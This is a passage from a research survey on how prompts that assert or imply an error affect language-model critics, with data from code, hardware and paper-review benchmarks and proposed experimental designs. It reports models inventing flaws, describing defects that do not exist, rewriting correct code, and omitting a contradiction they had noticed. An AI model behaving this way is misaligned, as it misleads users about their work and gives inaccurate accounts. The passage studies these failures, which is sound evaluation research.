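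The experiment doesn't measure false alarms either. The benchmark includes the sound version of every problem, but Li and colleagues never added the instruction to those versions. Along with the 40-point average gain, the instruction might have produced extra complaints about sound problems. Its wording allows the answer that nothing is wrong, so there is no particular reason to expect many, but the experiment can't rule them out.

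In some cases the instruction changed what the model reported more than what it detected. In one problem, the amount of yarn Mariah had used from a 364-yard skein was given as both a quarter of the skein and 182 yards, which is half. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly noted the contradiction in its reasoning, but settled on 182 yards and did not mention the conflict in its final answer. On the easier problems, R1's responses to flawed questions averaged 2,590 tokens without the instruction and 1,014 with it. A plausible reason is that the model spent less time trying to explain a contradiction away when it had permission to report it.

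### A prompt that states the maximum

Yang cites a medical competition, MEDIQA-CORR 2024, as evidence that real evaluations already put error counts into their prompts. *Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes the organisers' GPT-4 baseline. They instructed the model to check a clinical note sentence by sentence and told it, "The text is either correct or contains one error." The model was to answer CORRECT if the note had no error, and otherwise to give the number of the faulty sentence and a corrected version.

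Unlike ErrorBench's counts, the sentence was true of every note in the competition and left open whether a particular note had an error. The organisers scored whether the model correctly called a note sound or flawed, and the prompt didn't give that answer away, so by this test the instruction is close to neutral. But it does limit the model to one error per note. A critic like GPT-5.4, which listed 12 errors where an annotator saw five, would have to choose its best candidate, and the score would hide its over-reporting.

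The wording also didn't push every model towards finding an error. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) gave the same prompt to other models on 925 notes, 51.3% of which had an error. ChatGPT correctly judged whether there was an error in 48.1% of the notes, and identified the sentence with the error, or correctly reported no error, in 48.0%. Answering CORRECT every time would have scored 48.7% on both measures, so ChatGPT probably called nearly every note correct. The GPT-4 baseline correctly judged whether there was an error in 65.6% of the notes.

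One competing team used a much stronger cue. Gema, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024*, trained a smaller model to predict where the error was, then put its prediction into the larger model's prompt as a hint. This is a sensible way to build a system that corrects notes, but it would be a misleading test of the larger model's own ability to find errors, because the score would depend partly on how accurate the hints were.

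### Compliance or poor judgment

An invented flaw is a reported flaw that the item doesn't contain. Reporting one may be reasonable when the prompt says that an error exists. Suppose a critic reads a three-step proof and gives the first step a 3% chance of being wrong and the other two 1% each. The prompt then says that exactly one step is wrong. If the critic believes this and the doubts are independent, each step's chance of being the faulty one is its odds of being wrong divided by the sum of all three odds. For the first step that is 0.031 / 0.051, or about 60%. The critic should therefore name the first step, even though it was 97% sure that the step was sound before the prompt said there was an error.

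On this view, the experimenter who lied about the proof is responsible for the invented flaw, because the critic's task was to find the weakest point and it did. Scoring its answer as a hallucination would confuse trust in the user with an inability to read proofs.

This argument is stronger for ErrorBench because its format left the models little room to object. A fixed instruction required them to list the errors in at most ten words each, give a total, and "not include any other text". If GPT-4o found one error in a passage and the prompt said there were six, it could disagree only by giving a different total, without explaining why. Yang accepts that the results could be due to instruction-following as well as anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen.

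The code-smell prompts went further and explicitly asked the model to assign a severity of "none". Fahad and colleagues also tried a prompt that called the user's claim "unverified" and told the model to look for specific signs of the smell before deciding. With this prompt, hit rates on feature envy rose from zero under the false premise to 39% for Qwen and 59% for Llama. The models could evidently recognise some of the smells they had denied. That supports the compliance reading, although the new prompt's checklist might have improved detection by itself.

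One argument for expecting more of a critic is that users who say their code has a bug are sometimes wrong, and a reviewer who always finds something is of little use to them. A candid critic that found no bug would say that it had looked and found nothing. The 60% in the example above also depends on treating the prompt as certain, and few statements by users deserve that much confidence.

How readily a critic should dispute a prompt's claim that an error exists depends on how well it can check the work. Suppose the critic expects such claims to be right 95% of the time, so the odds of an error are 19 to 1 before it reads the work. If it then finds no error in a short proof, where it would miss a real one only 1% of the time, the odds fall to 0.19 to 1, or a 16% chance of an error, and it should dispute the claim. If it finds none in a long paper, where it would miss half of all errors,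 the chance is still 90%. It should then admit that it can't find the error and perhaps suggest where to look. Falsely telling a critic that an error exists is therefore a fairer test of candour on short items that it can check completely.

A critic that trusts a prompt's claim that an error exists can reasonably name a weak point, but that trust doesn't justify describing the point falsely. For a sound proof, "If there is an error, it is most likely in step 4" may be a reasonable answer, but "Step 4 divides by zero" would be false. Shahriar and colleagues found false descriptions of this kind when they varied who had supposedly written a piece of code. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable pieces of code only when the prompt credited them to a senior security engineer. It identified the real vulnerability in two, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five. In one of the five, duplicate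 names in the input could crash the program, but the model reported a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid) that the code didn't contain.

They also argue more generally that the models were biased. If a VULNERABLE label only made a model look harder, false alarms shouldn't rise, because a closer look at safe code would find nothing. But a model that treated the label as evidence and lowered its threshold would also raise more false alarms, as an ideal observer does when the stated share of flawed items goes up. The higher false-alarm rate is therefore compatible with sensible reliance on a scanner, though the made-up pointer problem is much harder to defend.

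### Data that would separate the two explanations

A better prompt should stop a critic that invents flaws because it is following instructions, but it won't be enough for a critic that misreads sound work as flawed. Telling these cases apart requires flawless items, a prompt containing the false statement that they have an error, and an answer format that lets the critic object. Shahriar and colleagues came closest to this design, since their models could answer SAFE about code described as vulnerable in the prompt. But they limited each explanation to ten words, which left the models little room to express doubt.

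With a freer format, researchers could sort the responses by whether the critic disputes the premise, hedges, or confidently names a flaw that isn't there. They could use the scheme from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which was developed on questions containing false factual statements and labels individual phrases as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. Phrase-level labels are useful because one response can do several of these things. When users asked for study resources or academic papers on a false statement, 65% of the responses pushed back somewhere, and 29% mixed pushback with affirmation. A critic might similarly write that a proof looks sound and then name an "error" in it, and a single label for the whole response would record only one of these judgments.

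Asking for a numerical probability would also help. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests whether critics can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its prompt has separate questions for whether there is an error, which step it is in, and how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the solution contains a real error. A critic that names step 4 but puts the chance of any error at 10% has named a step to comply with the prompt, even though it considers an error unlikely. A high probability is harder to interpret, because a critic that accepted the prompt's claim that an error exists would also give one.

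To interpret a high figure, the experimenter could ask about the same step in a new conversation with a neutral instruction. If the critic still calls the step wrong, it has misjudged the step, and the false premise didn't cause the mistake. If it now calls the step correct, the premise caused the earlier answer, either because the critic believed the premise or because it went along with the premise without believing it.

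Changing the source of the claim could show whether a critic believes it or only complies with the prompt. One version of the prompt might attribute the claim to a checker that is right 95% of the time, and another to one that is right half the time. A critic that weighs the claim as evidence should invent far fewer flaws in the second version, while one that only complies would invent about as many in both.

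## When the task implies an error without saying so

The request "Find the bug in this function" assumes that the function has a bug without saying so. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. An experimenter can easily include one by accident, and a critic can't dispute it as directly as it could dispute a false statement.

### Five kinds of cue

Error-implying instructions differ mainly in what they allow a critic to answer when it has found nothing.

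| Cue | Sample wording | What a critic with nothing to report can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request to find | "Find the bug." | "I found none", which looks like failing the task |
| Request to explain and fix | "Explain the fault and fix it." | The same work unchanged, with no true explanation to give |
| Quota | "List three weaknesses." | Nothing that meets the request, so it must refuse or pad the list |
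| Format with no empty answer | "Give the number of the wrong step." | No valid answer, unless the format reserves a value such as 0 |
| Long checklist | "Count the logic, style, speed and other issues." | Zero in every category |

The most restrictive tasks set a quota, such as three weaknesses per paper. A critic that obeys the quota has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, however able it is. Evaluators can learn only from which weaknesses it names, and some of those will be right by luck. If a proof has twelve steps and one is wrong, a critic that names three steps at random will include the wrong one a quarter of the time.

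A checklist lets the critic report no flaws, but it can also widen what counts as a flaw. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) used a prompt that asks for seven counts, including formatting, readability and performance issues. A program that passes every test may still have an awkward variable name, so a critic can honestly report a non-zero total even for one the experimenter considers flawless.

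Published prompts often combine cues that an error exists. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses the instruction "Debug the given Python code that contains errors", which both asks for a fix and states that the code has errors. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025) uses the nearly neutral question "Are there any compile-time, runtime, logical errors, or vulnerabilities in the following code?" With harder bugs, however, the researchers gave a model further hints when its first answers turned up nothing useful, and repeating a question suggests that "none" was the wrong answer.

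### Asking for a fix when nothing is broken

*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) asked models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol returned 48% of them unchanged, and three other recent models returned 22% to 40% unchanged. A changed program isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the model may only have tidied the code. Only 9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's outputs failed the tests, so most of its edits did no detectable harm.

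One prompt told the model to check for a bug first and to return the code unchanged if there was none. In all 13 model versions tested with it, the share of programs left unchanged rose, by 14 to 44 percentage points. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, it rose from 31% to 76%. The new prompt also changed the label above the program from "Buggy code:" to "Code:", so the experiment can't separate the effects of the new label, the request to check, and the permission to leave the code unchanged.

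The models' written reasoning suggests that they use such cues. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro debugged faulty programs, it argued an average of about twice per problem that, given the prompt, a bug must exist.

Training only on buggy programs can also make a model more likely to change correct ones. Zhan and colleagues trained three Qwen models to repair programs that all had bugs, rewarding them only for passing tests. The share of correct programs that the models left alone fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the researchers added correct programs to the training data of the two smaller models, that share rose above 70%, even though the prompt was the same. Two critics can therefore respond differently to "fix the bug" because of their training data.

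Letting a model answer that there are no errors doesn't always stop it from inventing them. Wang-Lin and colleagues told two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, that a program "may or may not contain bugs". On each turn, the models could make one edit or write "- None", and they then saw the resulting program with no record of earlier edits. In runs that began with a correct program, when the current version was correct, the next edit broke it 29% of the time for Gemini and 42% for Qwen. In one run, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a formula, calling it a bug, and on the next turn called its absence a bug and put it back.

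That prompt was not perfectly neutral, since asking for "the single most important bug, if any" hints that there are several. But another format in the same study had no "None" option and asked only for the corrected program, and it did less damage (17% and 10%). The formats also differed in other ways, including how much of the program the model could change at once. Still, these models evidently invented bugs for reasons other than the lack of a "None" option.

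### Verdict, explanation and repair

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* measured how false alarms change when a model must give more than a verdict. It paired each of over 700 small Python task descriptions from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged whether each program met its description, without running it.

The shortest prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". A longer one also asked for a brief explanation of why the code did or did not meet the requirement. The most detailed one asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was "no", an explanation of the problem and then a fix to the code.

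The paper's "false negatives" are false alarms on correct code, and its "false positives" are missed errors, so the hit rate is 100% minus its false-positive rate.

On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones when it gave only a verdict. When it also gave an explanation, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected about 380 correct ones. That is about ten more false alarms for each extra fault it caught. When it gave a fix as well, it rejected 451 correct programs, or 88% of them. The paper's table of rates shows that the rise from 184 to 451 took both additions, although its discussion attributes that rise and the fall from 19 to 0 to the same change.

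Most of this looks like a change in criterion. With the usual adjustment for a perfect hit rate, adding the explanation moved sensitivity (d′) from about 2.1 to 2.5 and the criterion (c) from about −0.7 to −1.9. GPT-4o was no worse at telling faulty code from correct code, but it rejected programs on much less evidence.

The other models were less consistent. The table gives the share of correct MBPP programs that each model rejected.

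| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 92% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 61% | 48% | 74% |

Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, hardly affected Gemini and Claude, and made Mistral more lenient. Adding a request for a fix raised false alarms in every model except Llama, but some of these differences are too small to trust. In a later experiment with the same full prompt, the paper's baseline for Gemini on MBPP is 30%, which would turn Gemini's increase into a decrease. The large increases for GPT-4o and Mistral remain when that experiment's baselines are used.

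It is also debatable whether these prompts imply an error. The request for an explanation applied equally to both verdicts, yet it produced GPT-4o's largest jump. The full prompt suggests an error more strongly, because two of its three steps apply only if the code is wrong. But a model could answer "yes" and skip them, so the prompt doesn't presuppose a bug as "fix the bug" does. The study is better evidence that the work a prompt asks for can change the verdict than that presupposing an error does.

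### The reasons the models gave

The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs into twelve categories. Four of them covered 87%:

- **Logic error (48%).** The model claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without an input on which it would fail.
- **Added requirement (14%).** The model faulted the code for breaking a rule that the specification never stated.
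- **Boundary error (13%).** The model reported an off-by-one mistake or a wrong limit where the code was right.
- **Misread specification (12%).** The model misunderstood or overlooked part of what the description asked for.

The smaller categories included unlikely edge cases, assumed input types, imagined crashes, and complaints about speed, style or rounding. Few of the models' criticisms were about style or speed, so most were claims that the code would not work correctly.

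Some of these objections may have been reasonable. As the paper acknowledges, a short description can have more than one sensible reading, and the reference program follows only one. A critic that follows another will appear to have added a requirement or misread the specification. This affects the overall level of false alarms more than the comparison between prompts, since every prompt used the same descriptions.

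GPT-4o's explanations sometimes gave no support for its verdict. A separate check found 61 cases in which the two contradicted each other, and in 93% of them GPT-4o had rejected the code while describing it as correct. When Gemini contradicted itself, it usually accepted the code and then described a fault.

The researchers also tested the fixes that models proposed when they rejected a program. They ran the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they changed the verdict to "yes". On MBPP, this cut the average false-alarm rate across the five models from 69% to 29%, which means many of the fixes repaired nothing. No model's miss rate rose by more than 2.5 points on any benchmark. However, the tests were unusually good, and a team that already has such tests needs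 a critic's verdict less.

### Longer prompts for judges that check answers

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a similar shift in newer models. Ten models judged 600 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. Each judge saw the question, the proposed answer and the verified correct answer, so it mostly had to compare two answers. The study used three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort.

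Between the shortest and longest prompts, leniency fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy barely changed (96.6% and 96.0%). Leniency here is the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, not the share of wrong answers it accepted. A judge that made only one mistake in 600 would therefore have a leniency of either 0% or 100%.

The number of errors makes the change clearer. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts across the ten models and two effort levels.

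| Prompt | Errors | Wrong answers accepted (misses) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 406 | 330 | 76 |
| Longest | 475 | 249 | 226 |

With the longest prompt, false alarms tripled while misses fell by a quarter. Two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, account for about two-thirds of the extra false alarms. Terra's rose from 9 to 56 while its misses stayed at 22, and DeepSeek's rose from 4 to 54 while its misses went from 19 to 22. Neither model caught more errors, so a lower criterion for reporting an error can't be the whole explanation, and the prompt also made these two judges worse at the task.

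The researchers treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the 60 judges (each a combination of model, prompt and effort) agreed on it, and they settled the other 47 cases by hand. These counts would therefore miss an error that nearly all the judges shared.

### Length, criteria and reasoning as rival explanations

The longest prompt in that study added principles for judging, a five-step procedure and 14 worked examples. Any of these could make a judge stricter, even though the prompt never suggested that an answer was wrong.

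The principles are the most likely cause, because they changed the standard. Under one of them, a single critical error makes the whole response false, even if the final answer looks plausible. The procedure also required the judge to check the reasoning after finding that the final answer matched. A judge that rejected a right answer because of a slip in its derivation was therefore following instructions, but the scoring counted the rejection as an error. The examples may also have contributed if their verdicts were mostly "false".

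Extra reasoning is a less convincing explanation. Judges at low and medium effort had almost the same accuracy and leniency. In the code-review study, both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't have changed the verdict of a model that followed this order. A model may still judge differently when it expects to explain its verdict.

Coding agents provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from real software projects, but had already applied the correct fix to the code. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. The table shows how often two models did this under four different instructions.

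| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or abstain if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The last two instructions both ask the agent to reproduce the bug first, and differ mainly in whether they allow for finding no bug. Allowing for this improved results by 15 points for Sonnet and 41 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Asking for reproduction without allowing for it made no difference for Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to edit working code. More reasoning effort had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini. Some agents edited the code even after finding that the bug was gone, so part of the problem was compliance with the request rather than failure to recognise working code.

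The same instruction, which gave agents permission to abstain, also made them wrongly do nothing more often when a weaker model had left a faulty or incomplete fix in place. On 150 such tasks, the rate rose from 71% to 81% for Sonnet and from 77% to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini. The instruction had no clear effect on how often the agents repaired bugs that nobody had yet tried to fix. An explicit option to abstain can therefore push a critic towards "no flaw" in doubtful cases, so an experimenter shouldn't assume that a prompt is neutral just because it offers one.

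These agents were repairing code in response to a bug report, which itself asserts that there is a bug. For critics, a cleaner experiment would use two prompts with the same steps, nearly the same length and the same empty answer:

- **With the presupposition:** "Read each step. Check it against the steps before it. Then identify the error and explain it. Write NONE if you cannot find it."
- **Without it:** "Read each step. Check it against the steps before it. Then decide whether there is an error and explain why. Write NONE if there isn't one."

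Dropping the first two sentences of each long prompt gives a short pair, for four prompts in all. The experimenter would run all four on the same flawed items and flawless controls, with the same definition of a flaw. If presupposing an error makes critics stricter, the prompts that do so will produce more false alarms at both lengths. If the added steps are responsible, the long prompts will produce more false alarms whether or not they presuppose an error. A fifth prompt, padded with irrelevant text to the length of the long ones, would separate the effect of the steps from that of length. Each prompt would also need several paraphrases, because a single unusual phrase could otherwise produce the whole difference.

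Critics given the same written steps may still do different amounts of reasoning. A critic may search for longer when the task implies that there is an error, just as the students searched for longer when they expected a target in every display. The experimenter should record how much the critic writes before it answers, but shouldn't adjust the results for that length, because a longer search may be one way the presupposition affects them.

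## Telling real detections from invented flaws

If an evaluation scores only the verdict, a critic that objects to every item has a hit rate of 100%, whether or not it finds any of the flaws. For example, it would score a hit on a proof with a sign error in step 9 by objecting to step 2, which is sound.

A simple model shows how much of a hit rate could be unearned. Suppose the critic really finds the flaw in a share g of the flawed items. In the rest it notices nothing wrong that is actually there, so it flags them as often as it flags sound items, which is its false-alarm rate, F. Its hit rate is then:

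H = g + (1 − g)F

Solving for g gives:

g = (H − F) / (1 − F)

For a critic with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, g is 87.5%, so only 2.5 points of the hit rate come from luck. If the false-alarm rate were 80%, g would be 50%, and 40 points would come from luck. The model is cruder than signal detection theory because it treats finding a flaw as all or nothing. A more direct approach is to read the critic's reasons and count a hit only if the critic names the actual flaw.

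### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*RTLReviewBench* did this for hardware code, using 114 matched pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Both modules in a pair have the same specification, but one passes a simulation test and the other fails it. Language models produced 97 of the buggy modules while trying to write correct code, and engineers wrote the bugs in the other 17 by hand. Twelve models each saw the specification and one module at a time, answered "correct" or "buggy" or abstained, and gave a short reason. The prompt was close to neutral, although it warned the models not to assume that code with valid syntax worked correctly.

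Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, and Llama 3.3 70B missed 26.3%. The models differed much more on the correct modules, rejecting between 1.8% and 58.8% of them. Altogether, they rejected 325 correct modules and missed 59 bugs. In some rejections, the models misapplied Verilog's rules. For instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash was 98% confident that an operation would cut a number to four bits, but Verilog extends it to eight in that context. In other rejections, the models invented requirements about timing or resets, or objected to legal constructs.

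Critics sometimes miss real flaws more often than they invent them. In *M-GATE*, where models judged whether single sentences were grammatical, they accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. The benchmark records only yes-or-no answers, so it can't show whether a model that flagged a bad sentence had noticed the actual mistake.

The hardware study audited the reasons given for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each reason with the specification, both modules and the output of the failed simulation, without being told which model had written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled most of their disagreements. Of the reasons, 94% identified the real defect, at least in part. Fifty described a defect that didn't exist, and 23 were too vague to judge. The table compares four of the models, and its last column gives the value of g that the formula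 predicts.

| Model | Buggy modules flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Correct modules flagged | Predicted real detections (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 99.1% | 5.3% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 92.1% | 28.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 90.4% | 58.8% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 41.2% | 55.2% |

Llama called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained 41% of them. The formula predicts 55%. The gap may exist because some of Llama's 23 vague reasons reflected real detection of the right defect. If all 23 did, its share of real detections would be 61%.

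When a hit requires the right reason, H and F measure different kinds of response, so J and d′ lose their usual meaning. For example, Llama's right-reason hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 41%, but this doesn't show that it was guessing. A critic that flagged 41% of modules at random would rarely name the actual defect in the buggy ones.

Checking whether a critic's reasons are correct can't replace testing it on work that has no flaws. GPT-4.1 correctly explained 90% of the bugs, but it also rejected 59% of the correct modules for defects it had invented.

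Scoring only the verdict can also rank critics wrongly on particular items. In one module, the reset could take effect at any time, although the specification required everything to happen on a clock edge. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 called the module buggy, but they blamed a legal construct and never mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted that construct but overlooked the reset. None of the three found the defect, but the two GPT models were credited with a hit and Gemini was not.

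### When even the right reason can be a guess

If a test contains only one kind of flaw, a critic can give the right reason without checking anything. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) includes controls designed to catch this. The critics checked whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The publisher's index records which standards have been replaced by newer ones.

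For each of 48 replaced standards, the researchers wrote a flawed answer that cited the old standard after its replacement. They also prepared three sound answers:

- one citing the new standard;
- one citing the old standard on a date before it was replaced;
- one citing a different old standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

The second of these is the flawed answer with only the date changed. In a pilot, for 42 of the 48 flawed answers, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly said that the cited standard had been replaced. It also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date. It was evidently flagging old citations without comparing dates, which the right-reason hit rate of 88% would not have revealed on its own. False alarms fell to 5 when the prompt included two worked examples, one showing a correct answer being accepted. The four judges in the main experiment raised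 between 0 and 3 false alarms each.

Shah and colleagues applied the same rule to sound answers, counting a false alarm only if the critic made a mistaken claim about whether a document was in force. This choice of rule greatly affected the results. Of the 48 answers citing the new standard, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22, but neither ever wrongly said that the standard was out of date. The researchers suspect that the critics raised these other objections because the question used the old standard's title.

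An experiment that measures one skill can reasonably ignore off-topic objections. But someone who uses the critic still has to read them, so false alarm counts with and without them are both worth reporting. Accepting any objection as a hit but counting only on-topic objections as false alarms is harder to defend, because it inflates every critic's score, especially the scores of those that object most.

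### Reasons before verdicts

The order in which a critic writes its verdict and its reason can change both. The hardware study normally asked for the verdict first. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. For example, Gemma 4 31B labeled a module correct, worked through the module's logic, and concluded that the implementation was buggy.

A revised prompt instructed the model to give its reason first and to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers tried each one alone on the three models that had gained most from the combination. The table gives hits and false alarms.

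| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 98% / 59% | 97% / 54% | 96% / 39% |
| Verdict first, with tracing | 96% / 61% | 96% / 59% | 98% / 34% |
| Reason first | 89% / 33% | 87% / 24% | 97% / 27% |
| Reason first, with tracing | 91% / 19% | 86% / 18% | 96% / 16% |

Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. The tracing instruction added about 5 points when the reason came first, but it didn't help when the verdict came first, even though it roughly tripled the length of the answers. Once the models had written a verdict, later reasoning seems not to have affected it.

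The study presents this as a cure for excessive rejection, but for the two GPT models much of the change was in the criterion. Between the first and last rows, GPT-4.1's c rose from −1.16 to −0.24 while its d′ rose only from 1.9 to 2.2, and it missed five times as many bugs. GPT-4.1 mini changed similarly. Gemma improved more clearly, with d′ rising from 2.1 to 2.8 and no extra misses. The d′ figures are rough because some hit rates are based on only two to four missed bugs.

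For Llama, the full prompt lowered hits from 74% to 64% and false alarms from 41% to 29%, but d′ stayed at about 0.9. Two laboratories that ordered the same two fields differently could therefore report quite different hit rates for the same critic.

Asking the same model about each module five times and taking the majority vote didn't help. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly for the three models tested, because all five votes agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules. Most of the invented flaws were consistent mistakes, which repetition can't expose.

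### Seeded flaws may be easier to find

Hit rates also depend on where the flaws came from. For 42 of the designs, *RTLReviewBench* included both a real bug, written by a language model, and a synthetic one, made by changing a single operation in the correct module. The twelve critic models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8%). False alarm rates were similar, at 22% and 21%, as expected, since the correct modules were the same.

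The researchers suggest that a synthetic bug stands out because it changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model wrote to look right. The 504 verdicts come from only 42 designs, so a few difficult bugs could account for much of the gap. Llama alone made 9 of the 28 misses. Still, ten of the twelve models missed fewer synthetic bugs than real ones, so a test built entirely from synthetic flaws may overstate how many real flaws a critic would catch.

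### A false-positive rate that counts complaints

A review of a scientific paper usually contains many complaints, so an evaluator has to decide what to count. Zubeldia and colleagues credited a reviewer only for identifying the specific error they had inserted. They calculated their false-positive rate as a share of the complaints about unaltered papers, not as a share of the papers.

Two small open-weight reviewers had the highest false-positive rates and caught under 3% of the seeded errors. The other nine systems all had false-positive rates below 9% on the astrophysics papers. On the machine-learning papers, six of the nine were below 10%, and the other three, all single models with the 978-line prompt, ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

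Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that listed the four kinds of error to look for, with brief examples but little advice on how to check for them. Each table cell gives the share of seeded errors detected, followed by the false-positive rate.

| Model and field | One-sentence prompt | 471-word prompt | 978-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% / 8.7% | 68.9% / 17.1% | 61.3% / 3.4% |
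| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% / 1.0% | 52.5% / 19.3% | 53.3% / 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% / 7.0% | 20.9% / 27.3% | 37.3% / 5.6% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% / 9.2% | 76.1% / 21.4% | 81.1% / 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% / 5.9% | 65.9% / 10.9% | 72.2% / 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% / 3.5% | 48.9% / 21.4% | 51.1% / 22.7% |

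On astrophysics, naming the kinds of error raised detection but produced a much larger share of false complaints, most of them about mathematics. The full instructions kept all of the gain for Claude and increased it for Gemini, with a far smaller share of false complaints. On machine learning, the full instructions had no such consistent advantage. These results don't establish whether the 471-word prompt lowered the criterion, c, because c can't be calculated from a share of complaints.

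Even when a small share of a critic's complaints are false, a large share of papers can receive a false complaint. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 made 12 false complaints about the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers. These were only 9% of its complaints about those papers, but they averaged 0.8 per paper. If they were distributed at random, about 55% of the papers would have received at least one. The actual share could be anywhere from 7%, if all 12 concerned the same paper, to 80%, if each concerned a different one.

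The share of complaints that are false also depends on how many genuine mistakes the "clean" papers contain. A reviewer that complained about a flawless paper would have a rate of 100%, but its rate would fall on a careless paper, where many of its complaints would be valid. This rate is one minus precision, so it varies with the prevalence of natural flaws. GPT-5.5's 9% therefore can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 28.9% on hardware, which is a share of correct modules. Reporting how many papers received at least one false complaint, and the number of false complaints per paper, would make comparison easier.

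The share of false complaints also depends on what the complaints are about. Among the stronger systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues such as contradictions between sections. The 978-line prompt roughly halved the number of general complaints. This removed many valid complaints from the total, which helps explain why the share of GPT-5.5's complaints that were false rose on the machine-learning papers.

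### Controls that contain flaws

If a supposedly flawless control has a flaw, a critic that finds it is charged with a false alarm. Suppose a share ε of the controls are secretly flawed, and the critic catches these hidden flaws as often as it catches known ones. Its apparent false-alarm rate is:

apparent F = (1 − ε)F + εH

If a critic has a true false-alarm rate of 4% and a hit rate of 90%, and 5% of the controls contain hidden flaws, its apparent false-alarm rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 90% = 8.3%. That is about double the true rate, and more than half of the apparent false alarms are real detections. A weaker critic with the same true false-alarm rate but a hit rate of 50% would have an apparent rate of 6.3%, so contaminated controls make the better critic look worse. The effect is smaller if the hidden flaws are unusually subtle, which is likely when experts have already checked the controls.

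*RTLReviewBench* includes one faulty module among its supposedly correct controls. A table in the specification requires an output of 1 for a certain combination of inputs, but the module outputs 0. It still passed its simulation test. All twelve models rejected it, and each rejection was counted as a false alarm. GPT-4.1 had 67 false alarms, so removing this control would barely change its false-alarm rate. Claude Haiku 5.5 had only two, so its rate would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%.

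The benchmark's six mislabelled pairs have the opposite fault. Their "buggy" modules worked as specified and failed the test only because of how the simulator handled timing and starting values. Critics that correctly accepted these modules were marked as missing a bug. The twelve models accepted them 59 times, which accounted for half of all misses in the original set of 120 pairs. Including the six pairs would raise the overall miss rate from 4.3% to 8.2% and count invented flaws in these modules as hits.

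Bad labels can produce a convincing but false finding. Before the researchers discovered the labelling errors, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs written by one specially trained code generator. All of those apparent misses came from three of the mislabelled modules. Nine of the twelve models caught all of that generator's other bugs.

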